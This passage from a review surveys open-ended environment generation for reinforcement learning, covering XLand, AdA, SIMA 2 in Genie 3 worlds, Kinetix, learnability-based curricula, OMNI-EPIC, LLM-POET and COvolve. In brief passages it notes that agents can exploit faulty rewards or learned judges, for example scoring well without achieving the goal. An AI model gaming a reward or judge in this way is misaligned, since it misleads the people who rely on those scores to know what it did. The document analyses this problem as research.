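Stooke and colleagues conclude that their final agent scores on every test level a human could solve. They examined the levels where no agent ever scored and found that people couldn't solve them either. Most of these levels required the agent to make an opponent hold something or stand on a particular floor. One rewarded step out of 900 is enough to count as scoring, so the conclusion is about how many levels the agent can score on, not how well it does on them.

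The filter mattered a great deal. In a separate comparison, training without it lowered the score at the 10th percentile by about 65%.

The team also wrote 42 tests by hand, many of which the generator would rarely or never produce. The final agent averaged 585 points on them. In capture the flag, it usually took the opponent's cube and returned home. As the hider in hide and seek, it often went up the ramp to the far side of a platform, so that the seeker had to go round. When its goal was to avoid holding a sphere but still keep it from reaching the bottom of a slope, it threw the sphere uphill and blocked it with its body.

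It failed completely on some others:

- **A chasm with an object on the far side.** The agent had to build a ramp across. It fell in and couldn't get out. Its training worlds never contained a place without an exit.
- **Several floors without ramps.** The agent had to build more than one ramp and didn't manage it.
- **A co-player that follows the agent.** The agent had to lead it onto a certain floor, which would have required finding out how the co-player behaves.

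The agent did build a ramp in one test, and the team presents this as tool use. It had to get near a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading up to it. It began throwing objects around, and after about five seconds a slab landed leaning against the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues admit that the throwing could have been a search for a hidden ramp or just a habit of moving things around when nothing works. Freezing the slab and climbing it are better evidence of skill than the throw.

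The XLand paper's example of trial and error is a puzzle with three cubes. The black and yellow cubes must both be near the purple one but not near each other, so the purple cube must sit between them. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them for most of a minute, then stopped when it hit on a correct arrangement. Because the agent doesn't receive its reward as an input, stopping suggests that it recognised success. The network's internal activity supports this, since the team could use it to tell whether the goal was currently met, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, where guessing gives 50%.

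The team selected both episodes, which are single cases, and doesn't say how often such behaviour occurs. The hide-and-seek results are stronger evidence. The team saved 13 versions of the agent during the last generation and had every pairing play hide and seek on 1,000 worlds. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking. Hide and seek was never a training game, but the agent had trained with goals such as seeing another player.

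### Do XLand's skills carry over?

Stooke and colleagues also ran the comparison most relevant to the objection. They took some of the hand-made tests and trained the agent for another 100 million steps on each, about 30 minutes of computation. For comparison, they trained a new agent on each of the same tests for the same number of steps.

| Agent | Average score, as a share of 900 points |
|---|---|
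| New agent, 100 million steps on the test | 9% |
| XLand agent, no practice on the test | 39% |
| XLand agent, 100 million further steps on the test | 77% |

In most cases the new agent never scored. After the extra training, the XLand agent learned to lead the follower to the right floor in an easier version of that test. This is a much larger benefit than free exploration gave in Gan and colleagues' sandbox. But the new tests used the same body, objects and relations as the training levels, and the XLand agent had already practised with them for billions of steps. The experiment shows that skills carry over between goals within XLand, but the team reports no test outside it.

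### AdA: rules that the agent has to discover

In the first XLand, a player can either see everything it needs to know or go and look for it. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules that a player may have to work out. Its agent is called AdA (Adaptive Agent).

A rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in the condition disappear and the listed objects appear. The level can show a rule to the player, hide it, or hide only some of its objects or relations.

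Suppose an agent's goal is to hold a purple cube, but the room contains only a yellow sphere, a black cube and a black pyramid. Bringing the sphere to the black cube produces a purple cube, while bringing it to the pyramid makes both disappear, and the attempt fails. If both rules are hidden, the agent can't tell from the room which pair is right. An agent that keeps no memory of earlier attempts will choose wrongly about half the time, however long it has trained.

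AdA gets several attempts, called trials, of 10 to 40 seconds each. The room resets between trials but AdA's memory doesn't. In the example, it could lose the sphere in the first trial, find the right pair in the second, and go straight to it in the third. Its network weights stay the same during the test. It learns to use its memory during training, where it is rewarded over many levels for what it achieves across one to six trials. Unlike the first XLand agent, AdA also receives its previous reward as an input.

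The agent's memory is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It can use information from thousands of earlier steps. When Bauer and colleagues replaced it with a simpler recurrent network, the agent didn't adapt.

The AdA paper estimates that the rules, goals and worlds allow more than 10⁴⁰ different levels. Its training pool, generated in advance, combines 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to give 25 billion levels. Prioritised level replay, ACCEL's forerunner, selected levels from this pool for training. It did better than a filter like the first XLand's, and both did much better than choosing levels at random.

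### How AdA compares with people

AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 generated levels that it had not encountered before. Bauer and colleagues also compared it with human players on 30 hand-made levels. The median score rose with the number of trials for both, and AdA's rose at least as steeply as the humans', especially over the first few trials.

People did better than AdA on some levels, including one where the player has to use an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in the training pool. AdA did better on others, probably those where precise control mattered. The human players also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

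AdA adapts on a "human timescale" only at test time. It trained for 100 billion steps and acts seven and a half times a second, so if each step is one observation, its training amounts to more than 400 years of continuous play. Human players also bring a lifetime of experience to the test, but that experience doesn't include XLand.

The team also varied the size of the network and of the pool:

- **Network size.** Scores rose steadily as the transformer grew from 6 million to 265 million weights. The gain was larger when AdA had more trials, and larger on the levels it found hardest. Measured against the cost of computation, the largest network wasn't always the best choice.
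- **Number of levels.** Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion did better than agents trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for a larger network. The bigger networks were probably overfitting to the smaller pool.
- **Complexity of levels.** A larger network helped less when the levels were simpler, for instance on flat ground.

Most of these comparisons use one training run per setting. Bauer and colleagues justify this by the small differences they saw between runs.

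### The plateau after a month

Hughes and colleagues, several of whom had worked on AdA, call it "finitely open-ended". An observer who watches successive versions of AdA keeps seeing new abilities, and the order in which they appear makes sense in retrospect. But novelty starts to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the levels and the size of the network.

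Bauer and colleagues' experiments are consistent with both causes, since a larger network and a larger pool each raised scores. They don't show which matters more at the plateau.

AdA can't have run out of levels, though. Even if every episode were a single trial of the shortest length, 75 steps, 100 billion steps would cover only 1.3 billion episodes, or about 5% of the pool. New levels had apparently stopped requiring the agent to learn much. This supports Jiang and colleagues' argument that learning in any fixed simulator eventually plateaus.

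### One task or many?

| | POET | XLand | AdA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Goal | Fixed | Varies | Varies |
| Other players | None | Vary | None, or vary |
| Rules for transforming objects | None | None | Vary |
| Body, senses, controls and laws of motion | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

Yu and colleagues' criterion treats tasks as distinct when no continuous setting connects them, and many XLand goals meet it. For example, no obvious setting turns holding a sphere into staying out of an opponent's sight. Depending on the goal, the agent carries, hides, chases, blocks and occasionally builds, whereas POET's walkers only travel.

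XLand's goals can all be described as bringing about certain spatial relations, but that is weak evidence that they are a single task, because the same description covers most of what people do with their hands.

The critic has a better point about the number of goals. Stooke and colleagues measure the distance between two goals as the share of predicate combinations on which one gives a reward and the other doesn't. The goals "see the yellow sphere" and "see the purple sphere" involve two predicates, which have four combinations of true and false. The goals disagree on two of the four, so the distance is ½. The distance between "see the yellow sphere" and "put the black cube near the yellow pyramid" is also ½, for the same reason. An agent that can already tell the colours apart needs no new skill when the colour changes, but it does need one to move a cube. Much of the variety in the 10¹⁸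 goals therefore comes from changes that require no new skill.

A single policy handles all these levels, including thousands it has never seen, so it must have learned something general. However, the XLand agent couldn't cope with an inescapable pit or build several ramps, and AdA couldn't use one object to move another. Training rarely or never required any of these. The objection's premise that agents learn only what their levels require therefore mostly holds, with the single ramp as a partial exception. But XLand's levels require several kinds of behaviour, so the claim that such benchmarks contain just one task doesn't hold for XLand.

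### Worlds generated by a video model

XLand's designers had to program every relation and rule. A learned world model, which is a neural network that predicts what an agent will see after each action, avoids this. Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts fast enough for a person or an agent to move through the result with a keyboard and mouse. A user describes a place in words or supplies a first image, and the model generates the rest as video. The environment encoding is then a sentence or a picture, and the model's training limits what can exist.

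In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team placed an agent in these worlds. The agent is a small version of the Gemini language model that the team trained further, mostly on recordings of people playing video games. It sees the screen, controls the keyboard and mouse as a player would, and takes instructions in ordinary language.

The team first tested it in games it hadn't trained on. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor did so in two. People who had never played averaged about 19% on their first attempts at a sample of these tasks, but the team warns against reading much into the comparison, because people and agents fail for different reasons.

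It then let the agent practise without human examples in ASKA, a Viking survival game. One Gemini model can propose the tasks, and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. On a fixed list of tasks, the agent at first succeeded on less than a quarter. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it passed 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. When Gemini also proposed the tasks, the agent learned to use the game's unfamiliar crafting menu and eventually built a shelter within an hour.

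The experiment in Genie 3 was smaller. The team trained the agent in generated city scenes and tested it in generated natural scenes. The tasks mostly involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop or a red mushroom outdoors. Training in the city raised scores on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tasks in natural scenes.

This is evidence that skill at finding things carries over to places that look quite different. The SIMA Team fairly calls it a first, preliminary example of learning inside a general world model. The comparison is with the same agent before practice, so it can't show whether the agent learned more in generated worlds than it would have from an equal amount of practice in an ordinary game.

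The scores also depend on a model's judgement. XLand can check whether a cube is near a pyramid because the simulator stores their positions. A generated video has no such record, so a model has to judge from the images. The team tuned the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings, but an agent trained against such a judge may learn to score well without achieving the goal.

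Genie 3's worlds can in principle vary much more than XLand's, including in how things move and respond. But in this experiment, nearly all the variation was in scenery. The agent always had the same controls and nearly always had to walk to something, so the objection applies more strongly here than to XLand. No algorithm generated new worlds in response to what the agent could do. The team notes that combining agents with generated worlds could lead to such a process, and cites POET as one of the ideas behind it.

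## Kinetix: random physics scenes under one goal

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a space of two-dimensional physics scenes in which an agent may have to drive a car, swing a pole, close a gripper or fire a thruster. The agent's body changes from scene to scene, but the goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one, whereas XLand keeps the body fixed and varies the goal. Matthews and colleagues contrast Kinetix with benchmarks such as POET's, which they say contain "just variations on a single task". However, POET's critics object mainly to its fixed goal, and Kinetix also has a fixed goal.

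### Four kinds of part

Every scene consists of circles, convex polygons, joints and thrusters. A joint connects two shapes at a point and either holds them rigidly or lets them turn, sometimes only within a set range. A turning joint can have a motor. A thruster pushes the shape it sits on in one direction. Each part has its own properties, such as a shape's position, density and friction, or a motor's speed and power.

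These parts are enough to build most of the standard problems in simulated control. A polygon on two motorised circles is a car. Several polygons in a chain, with motors and angle limits at the joints, make a walker. A pole attached to a cart by a motorless joint gives cart-pole, the classic balancing problem. Two motorised arms can grip an object, and two motorised flippers and a loose ball make a pinball table. The agent's body is therefore part of the level, whereas POET's encoding describes only the ground.

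Matthews and colleagues group scenes into three sizes by the largest number of parts they may contain:

| Size | Polygons | Circles | Joints | Thrusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Every scene also has a floor, a ceiling and two walls, which are large fixed polygons.

At each step the agent runs each motor forwards, backwards or not at all, and switches each thruster on or off. It observes every part and its properties, so it needs no memory. Its network is a transformer that treats the parts as a set of any size, so an agent trained on small scenes can act in large ones.

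### The goal and its reward

If the green shape touches the blue one, the agent receives +1 and the attempt ends. Some scenes also contain red shapes, and if green touches red, the agent receives −1 and the attempt ends. Successes are rare early in training, so the agent also gets a small reward at every step for closing the distance:

extra reward = κ × (dₜ − dₜ₊₁)

Here dₜ is the distance between the green and blue shapes at step t, and κ is a constant small enough that this reward doesn't outweigh the goal.

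Suppose κ is 0.1 and a car starts 4 units from a target on the far side of a gap. Driving to the edge, 1 unit from the target, earns 0.3. Backing up from the start to 6 units away for a run-up loses 0.2, and a jump that reaches the target then earns 0.6. The total is 0.4, the same as for a direct route, because the extra rewards add up to κ times the overall change in distance. A successful detour therefore loses almost no reward overall, but the penalty for backing up comes immediately, and an agent that backs up without making the jump does worse than one that stops at the edge. POET's walkers froze in front of wide gaps for a similar reason.

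### Generating and filtering scenes

The generator starts with an empty scene and adds shapes one at a time, either loose or attached to an existing shape. It rejects positions where shapes would collide at the start. Each scene gets exactly one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster. The software then runs the scene with the motors and thrusters off and discards it if green touches blue.

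Most random scenes are trivial or impossible. Matthews and colleagues have no practical way to identify the impossible ones in advance, so they leave that to the curriculum.

### Learnability

The curriculum comes from Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*. It scores a level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the agent currently succeeds. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the regret on a solvable level is 1 − p, since the best policy always succeeds. The two measures rank levels differently:

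| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Regret, if the level is solvable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Here p is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much the agent can still improve. Their product is roughly the improvement to expect from practice. It is also the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, so it is highest where the agent's results are least consistent.

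A solvable level that the agent never beats has the highest regret but a learnability of zero, the same as an impossible level. Scoring levels by learnability therefore doesn't require knowing which ones are solvable, but the agent won't deliberately practise a hard level until progress elsewhere gives it an occasional success there.

Rutherford and colleagues call their method Sampling For Learnability (SFL). With the settings used for Kinetix, it works as follows:

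1. Draw 12,288 random scenes.
2. Let the agent play each for 512 steps without learning, and record its success rate.
3. Keep the 1,024 scenes with the highest learnability.
4. Train for 128 updates, taking half the scenes from this set and drawing the other half at random.
5. Start again with new scenes.

The search is cheap. One round of it takes about 6.3 million simulated steps, while the training that follows takes 67 million.

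### Why estimates of regret can fail

Rutherford and colleagues developed SFL after regret-based methods gave disappointing results in a simulator where wheeled robots navigate by laser rangefinder. With four robots, neither prioritised level replay nor ACCEL beat training on random levels.

To find out why, they took an agent trained with prioritised replay and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1. For each level they calculated two common estimates of regret. The first, the agent's best return so far on the level minus the critic's predictions, had no relation to learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. The second, the average positive critic error that ACCEL used on the walker, was weakly related to learnability but so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered often scored as high as half-solved ones. Much of the training therefore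 went to levels where the agent had little left to learn. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the critic is the cause, since it has to predict returns for a robot that sees little of its surroundings.

Choosing levels by true regret worked better than choosing them by estimated regret. In the single-robot version, the team could calculate true regret as 1 − p by allowing only solvable levels. This curriculum matched SFL, but without the restriction it did badly because it favoured impossible levels.

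With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success rates on 10,000 random solvable levels, but SFL was more robust, doing clearly better when each method was scored on its own worst levels.

This definition of learnability applies only when each attempt either succeeds or fails and the simulator has no randomness. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the reward in other settings. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) also uses the learnability score to choose training questions for language models.

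### Regret-based curricula against random levels

Matthews and colleagues tried prioritised replay and ACCEL on medium and large Kinetix scenes, and neither did significantly better than random scenes. They conclude that such methods tend to fail when tasks are much more diverse. That may be right, but both methods scored scenes with an estimate based on the agent's best return, which Rutherford and colleagues had found uninformative, so we can't tell from these runs whether replaying and editing scenes would have worked with a better score.

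Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, found that the answer also depends on which random levels are used for comparison. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 curricula on terrain described by eight numbers, much as in POET. The table gives success rates for one robot, the Unitree Go1, on fairly easy random terrain and on structured terrain that no method had trained on, such as regular stairs.

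| Training levels | Random terrain | Structured terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Random, full range of difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Random, easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| Prioritised replay | 45.9% | 38.3% |
| Prioritised replay with learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% |
| Difficulty rises and falls with success | 62.3% | 45.8% |

ACCEL beat random levels from the full range but lost to easy random levels on random terrain. ACCEL also starts from easy levels, so part of its lead on POET's terrain may have come from that. Its editing may still have helped on the structured terrain, where it did better than easy random levels.

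The last row shows a simple curriculum that robotics engineers already use. Across 20 combinations of robot and test set, this curriculum was in the leading group 13 times and ACCEL was 11 times, while full-range random levels never were. Learnability gave no clear advantage over the usual score on this robot, but Gilewicz and colleagues used learnability inside prioritised replay, without SFL's regular search for new levels.

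### From random scenes to hand-made ones

In the main Kinetix experiments, Matthews and colleagues used SFL to train agents for five billion steps on random scenes of one size. They then tested the agents, without further training, on 74 hand-made levels of the three sizes.

- **Small.** The agent quickly learned to solve most of the hand-made levels.
- **Medium.** It solved a smaller share, but still a number of them.
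- **Large.** Its success rate rose slowly and unevenly.

Training with SFL beat training on random scenes at every scene size. On large scenes, an agent trained on random scenes did worse than one that acted at random. Matthews and colleagues suspect that random scenes are more often impossible at this size, which leaves the agent less useful practice.

Kinetix also examines what the agent had learned about controlling unfamiliar bodies. The blue shape was out of reach near the ceiling, so the best the agent could do was move its body directly underneath. It did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven body, and somewhat less well with a snake. With 2,000 random three-part bodies, it still tended to move the right way, though less reliably. An agent that acted at random showed no such tendency.

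### Fine-tuning

The team next took an agent trained on medium scenes and trained it further on each large hand-made level separately. This fine-tuning worked better overall than training a new agent from scratch on each level. On difficult versions of two standard robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, the fine-tuned agent learned to complete levels it had failed before, while the new agents couldn't complete them consistently. But on a level where a thruster-driven body has to get past large obstacles, the fine-tuned agent learned more slowly than the new one.

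The clearest gain came on Car-Ramp, where a car must first reverse away from the target to gain speed for a jump. New agents never reached the target in a billion steps of training on this level. An agent trained on large random scenes reached it in about 5% of its first attempts, and became reliable after a little fine-tuning. A 5% success rate gives a learnability of only 0.0475, but it is enough for ordinary training to build on. Training on random scenes apparently provided a stepping stone that practice on the level itself did not.

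Matthews and colleagues found only two of the 74 levels, Car-Ramp and the hard walker, that agents could solve with pre-training but not with direct training, and the Car-Ramp result comes from a single pre-trained agent. The savings in practice time also leave out the five billion steps of pre-training, which would take about 45 hours on one graphics processor for medium scenes. That much computation is worthwhile only if the same agent goes on to learn many levels.

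### A plateau that came from the learner

Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, ran the original set-up past five billion steps and found that the agent stopped improving before ten billion and then got worse.

They traced the problem to the learning algorithm, PPO, which repeatedly collects a batch of experience and then updates the policy. If the batches are small and the updates are large, the updates partly follow noise, and the policy moves back and forth around a good solution without settling on it. In a separate set of walking tasks, an agent that had stalled began to improve again as soon as the researchers limited how much the policy could change.

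Running more scenes at once gives PPO more data for each update and makes the updates smaller. When Beukman and colleagues went from 2,048 parallel scenes to more than a million, on 128 graphics processors, the agent kept improving for up to a trillion steps. The generator was the same, so the early plateau didn't mean that the agent had learned all it could from Kinetix. They measured this on random scenes, not the hand-made levels, so the result doesn't show how much better the agent became at walking or gripping.

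### One task or many?

Researchers who use Kinetix describe it differently. *DeepPHY* (2025), which tests vision-language models on physics problems, emphasizes that all the scenes share one objective. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025), a paper on robot control, treats 12 Kinetix levels as 12 tasks and trains a separate expert for each.

The case for treating Kinetix as one task is stronger than it first looks, because the laws of motion and the reward formula never change. The physics engine runs exactly the same instructions for a walker, a gripper and a pinball table, and only the data differ. Kinetix is in effect a working example of Jiang and colleagues' single large environment, indexed by scene.

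The goal also limits what a level can reward. An attempt ends at the first touch, so no level can directly reward an agent for keeping a pole upright or staying close to something, as XLand's goals can. A designer instead has to build a scene in which the agent must balance to reach the target.

On the other hand, the same command has different effects in different scenes. Running a motor forwards may roll a car, swing a leg or open a gripper, and the agent has to work out which from the parts it observes. Yu and colleagues' criterion also points to many tasks, because the number of joints is always whole and no continuous setting turns a car into a pinball table. But even here the criterion isn't decisive. If shapes could be arbitrarily small, a designer could turn one scene into another almost continuously, by shrinking the parts of the first to specks and growing the parts of the second.

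Matthews and colleagues trained a single agent on versions of seven standard simulated robots for 500 million steps in total, and a specialist on each robot for 100 million steps. The single agent learned to control all seven competently, though it needed more steps than a specialist to learn any one of them. On the walker, practice with the other robots helped, so the seven problems overlap at least in part.

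Researchers can test directly whether extra variety adds new skills or only new settings. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a grid world called Banyan, where an agent combines objects according to a recipe to make a goal object. They varied the maps, the objects in the recipes, or the structure of the recipes, then moved the agent to a new set of tasks. More variety of any kind reduced the drop in performance when the tasks changed. But only more variety in recipe structure clearly made later training more helpful, or less harmful, for performance on earlier tasks. Their explanation is that an agent can reuse the same order of steps on a new map or with new objects, but each new structure needs its own order.

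They then trained agents on ten sets of random Kinetix scenes in sequence. With 256 scenes in each set, the agent kept getting better from one set to the next but forgot much of what it had learned on the first. With 65,536 scenes in each, its success on new sets levelled off, while its success on the first set rose without further practice on it. Seth and colleagues conclude that training on very varied scenes refines the skills that scenes share at the expense of those particular to each. So practice on some Kinetix scenes can improve performance on others, but the shared skills don't cover everything an individual scene requires.

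## Environments written as code by language models

Every Kinetix scene uses the same few kinds of parts and ends when green touches blue, because Kinetix's designers wrote those rules into the software. POET's eight numbers and XLand's predicates impose similar limits. In all these systems, an algorithm chooses settings for a program that people wrote. In more recent systems, a language model writes the program, so a new level can have its own objects, goal and reward.

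POET can't build a bridge whose segments slide from side to side, because none of the numbers that define its environments describes movement. In a general programming language, a few lines of code can shift each segment slightly at every time step. Another line can reward the agent for reaching the far bank, standing on the third segment, or pushing a ball across. Most of these systems use Python, which is Turing complete, meaning it can express any calculation a computer can carry out. Any environment that a computer can simulate can therefore be written in Python. Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the POET paper, calls the ability to generate any possible learning environment "Darwin Completeness".

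The freedom of writing environments as code brings problems that POET didn't have. Any eight numbers within POET's limits produce a course, but a program may crash, or it may run and put the goal behind a wall that the agent can't get past. The reward can also be wrong. If the program for "kick the ball into the goal" gives the reward when the robot crosses the goal line, the agent may learn to walk into the goal without the ball.

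Almost any change to a program gives a new environment, so most new environments are pointless. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2024) argued in *OMNI* that countless uninteresting tasks remain even after an algorithm discards everything the agent can't currently learn, because minor variations of old tasks are learnable too. POET's score limits don't remove these variations, since a goal ten centimetres to the left of the old one may be neither too easy nor too hard for an agent that always kicks at the same angle. *OMNI* therefore uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the grounds that it has learned people's sense of this from their writing.

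### How OMNI-EPIC works

OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor and colleagues built, combines that idea with environments written in Python. The programs run in PyBullet, an existing physics simulator, and the agent is a simulated R2D2, the wheeled robot from *Star Wars*. It receives small images and readings from its joints, and it has six actions: do nothing, roll forward, roll backward, turn left, turn right and jump. The loop has six steps:

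1. **Archive.** The archive starts with three task descriptions. It later stores every task that an agent attempted, with its description, its code and whether the agent learned it.
2. **Proposal.** The software picks a task at random and collects the archived tasks most similar to it, including failures. It compares them by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. A language model reads these tasks and describes a new one that should be learnable and interesting.
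3. **Code.** A language model turns the description into a program with four main functions. One sets up the world, one moves it forward a step, one calculates the reward and one determines when the attempt is over. If the program doesn't run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
4. **Interestingness.** A language model compares the finished task with its nearest neighbours in the archive. If it judges that the task isn't interestingly new, the software discards it.
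5. **Training.** An agent learns the task by reinforcement learning, starting from a copy of the agent that solved the most similar earlier task.
6. **Success check.** A function that the language model wrote along with the environment tests whether the agent has done what the description asks. A solved task goes into the archive. After a failure, the model revises the environment, for instance by changing the reward or simplifying the world. If the agent still fails after a set number of revisions, the task enters the archive as a failure.

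OMNI-EPIC lacks two of POET's mechanisms. POET runs an agent on each new course to check whether it's too easy or too hard, whereas OMNI-EPIC uses a language model's guess based on earlier successes and failures, and the guess is tested only by training. OMNI-EPIC also copies an agent to each task only once, when the task is new, so an agent that later gains a skill can't move back to an older task, as POET's upright walker did.

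The separate success check protects against some faulty rewards. For "run forward", a useful reward function rewards speed at every step, while the check only tests whether the robot has passed a certain point. An agent that exploits a quirk of the reward still has to pass the check. But one model writes both functions from the same description, so a misunderstanding can end up in both.

The code of one published program, *Construction Site Cleanup*, doesn't match its description. In the description, the robot must pick up 15 pieces of debris, carry them one at a time to the right bins, avoid a bulldozer and an excavator, and return to where it started. In the code, a piece counts as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once it then touches the right bin. The bins are solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them, and the robot can push several pieces at once. The excavator is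 a ball moving in a circle. The reward and the success check both use the same record of which pieces are "placed". The program is a reasonable pushing task for a robot without hands.

### What OMNI-EPIC produced

*Construction Site Cleanup* comes from a 200-iteration run that Faldor and colleagues used to see how widely the proposed tasks would vary. They trained no agents and assumed that every task was solvable. Some tasks involved kicking a ball into a goal, and neighbouring ones added moving targets or obstacles. Others involved delivering objects to containers, or crossing platforms and rough ground. None of the three starting tasks had moving objects, but the run produced sliding platforms, buttons and levers.

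The run also produced groups of similar tasks. In one group, the robot always has to fetch something and bring it back. One version is outdoors, another is in connected rooms with a five-minute limit, and a third is on two floors joined by a ramp, with a three-minute limit. The ramp might require a new skill, but changing the time limit is the kind of parametric variation that critics found in POET.

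Faldor and colleagues also did five shorter runs with training. In the one they describe in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the language model rejected one as uninteresting. Some of the solved tasks built on earlier ones. For example, an agent that had learned to cross a bridge with moving segments went on to cross one that also had gaps. Failures influenced the proposals too. After an agent couldn't push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing, which kept them learnable but steered the run away from something its agents couldn't do.

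The number of solved tasks depends on how accurate the success checks are. When 50 people judged whether agents had completed their tasks, they agreed with the checks 72.7% of the time. Faldor and colleagues also tried having a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, judge success from snapshots of the agent's behaviour, but found it too inaccurate. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so they may now be accurate enough.

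### What the diversity measures count

OMNI-EPIC compares its full system with two reduced versions, one without the archive and one that keeps the archive but drops interestingness from both the instructions for proposing tasks and the later check.

OMNI-EPIC measured diversity by computing an embedding of each task's text and code, compressing it to two numbers, and counting how many cells of a two-dimensional grid contained at least one task. The full system filled significantly more cells than either reduced version (p < 0.05), in three runs of each without training. The significance is doubtful, since an exact version of the test can't give a p-value below 0.05 with only three runs per version.

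A filled cell in the map represents a task's wording and code, and no agent attempted any of the tasks. Faldor and colleagues use the example of kicking a ball at a moving target and steering it round the same target to explain how two tasks can share a simulated world and differ only in their reward. The two programs would be nearly identical and would probably land close together on the map, although the tasks call for opposite behaviour. Fetching a brick from a building site and fetching a book from a library would probably land further apart, although a robot that can do one may need to learn little to do the other.

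Their second measure, taken from the runs with training, is the ANNECS count with a condition they added on interestingness. OMNI-EPIC again beat both reduced versions, and its count rose until the end of the runs. This comparison is statistically sounder because it uses five runs of each version. However, the version without interestingness was at a disadvantage, because the measure includes a condition on the very thing the team had removed from it.

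### LLM-POET: a language model draws the terrain

*LLM-POET* (2024) stays much closer to the original algorithm, keeping the loop of Enhanced POET but generating the terrain with a language model instead of a small network. It uses the simulator Evolution Gym, in which soft robots made of blocks move through a world also made of blocks. The language model receives a description in ordinary language and returns the level as a string of characters, which the software converts into terrain.

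The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on hand-drawn levels paired with captions. It could then build levels for words such as "pyramid" and "spiky", which appeared in none of the captions. So it could apply what it had learned from general text to drawing levels, which Enhanced POET's network couldn't do.

The language model in LLM-POET writes a layout, not a program. It can't invent a new goal or a new rule of motion, so the objection that POET varies one task applies to LLM-POET almost unchanged. A pyramid is easier to name than a bumpy slope drawn by a network, but the robot's task is still to cross the terrain.

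### COvolve: programs on both sides

OMNI-EPIC trains a neural network on each task. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, had a language model, GPT-5.2, write the agents as well as the levels, so that both are Python programs. They treat the process as a game in which one side writes policies that succeed and the other writes levels where those policies fail. Each round has four steps:

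1. The model writes several altered versions of an earlier policy, and the software keeps the one that succeeds most often on the newest level.
2. The software runs every policy on every level, 100 attempts per pair, and records the success rates.
3. It calculates the mixture of policies whose worst success rate on any level is as high as possible.
4. The model receives the code of the policies and their shares in the mixture, and writes several altered versions of the newest level. The software keeps the one where the mixture succeeds least often.

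Write mᵢⱼ for the success rate of policy i on level j, and pᵢ for the probability of using policy i. The mixture in step 3 is

p* = the p that maximises [ the smallest value, over all levels j, of p₁m₁ⱼ + p₂m₂ⱼ + … ]

Game theorists call the solution a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium. An invented case with two policies and two levels shows what it does:

| | Old level | New level | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
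| Policy A | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Policy B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Equilibrium: A 38%, B 62% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Policy B alone has a slightly better average (0.65), so the equilibrium gives up a little average performance for a much better worst case. The agent draws one policy at the start of an attempt and keeps it to the end, so the mixture never combines A's skill with B's. An agent that could recognise the level and pick the right policy would succeed 100% of the time on the old level and 90% on the new one. The equilibrium mixture is therefore a set of specialists drawn with well-chosen probabilities, rather than one policy that can handle all the levels.

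A level writer that tries to make policies fail could write impossible levels, as a minimax teacher can. Sygkounas and colleagues prevent this by giving the model functions that it must use and may not change. In the maze domain, one function searches for a route from the start to the goal, and the program has to redraw any layout that has no route.

### COvolve's results in three domains

In MiniGrid, a set of grid mazes, the agent must reach a goal tile and may need to fetch coloured keys for locked doors. In the second domain, built with the PyGame library, a disc moves through a two-dimensional space full of rectangular obstacles. The third is CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, where a car follows a fixed route through a town with traffic lights, pedestrians and other cars.

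The levels became harder in all three domains. Mazes grew larger and gained chains of locked doors, and the PyGame obstacles formed corridors with long detours. In CARLA, other cars braked without warning and parked vehicles narrowed the lane. Policies written only for the newest level often did worse on earlier ones, while the equilibrium mixture maintained its performance across all the levels. In the main maze run, though, the newest policy was also the best on average, so there was less forgetting to prevent.

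Sygkounas and colleagues then tested the results on standard levels that hadn't appeared in the process. The table gives average success over two runs of 100 attempts each.

| Test | Newest policy only | All policies, equally often | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
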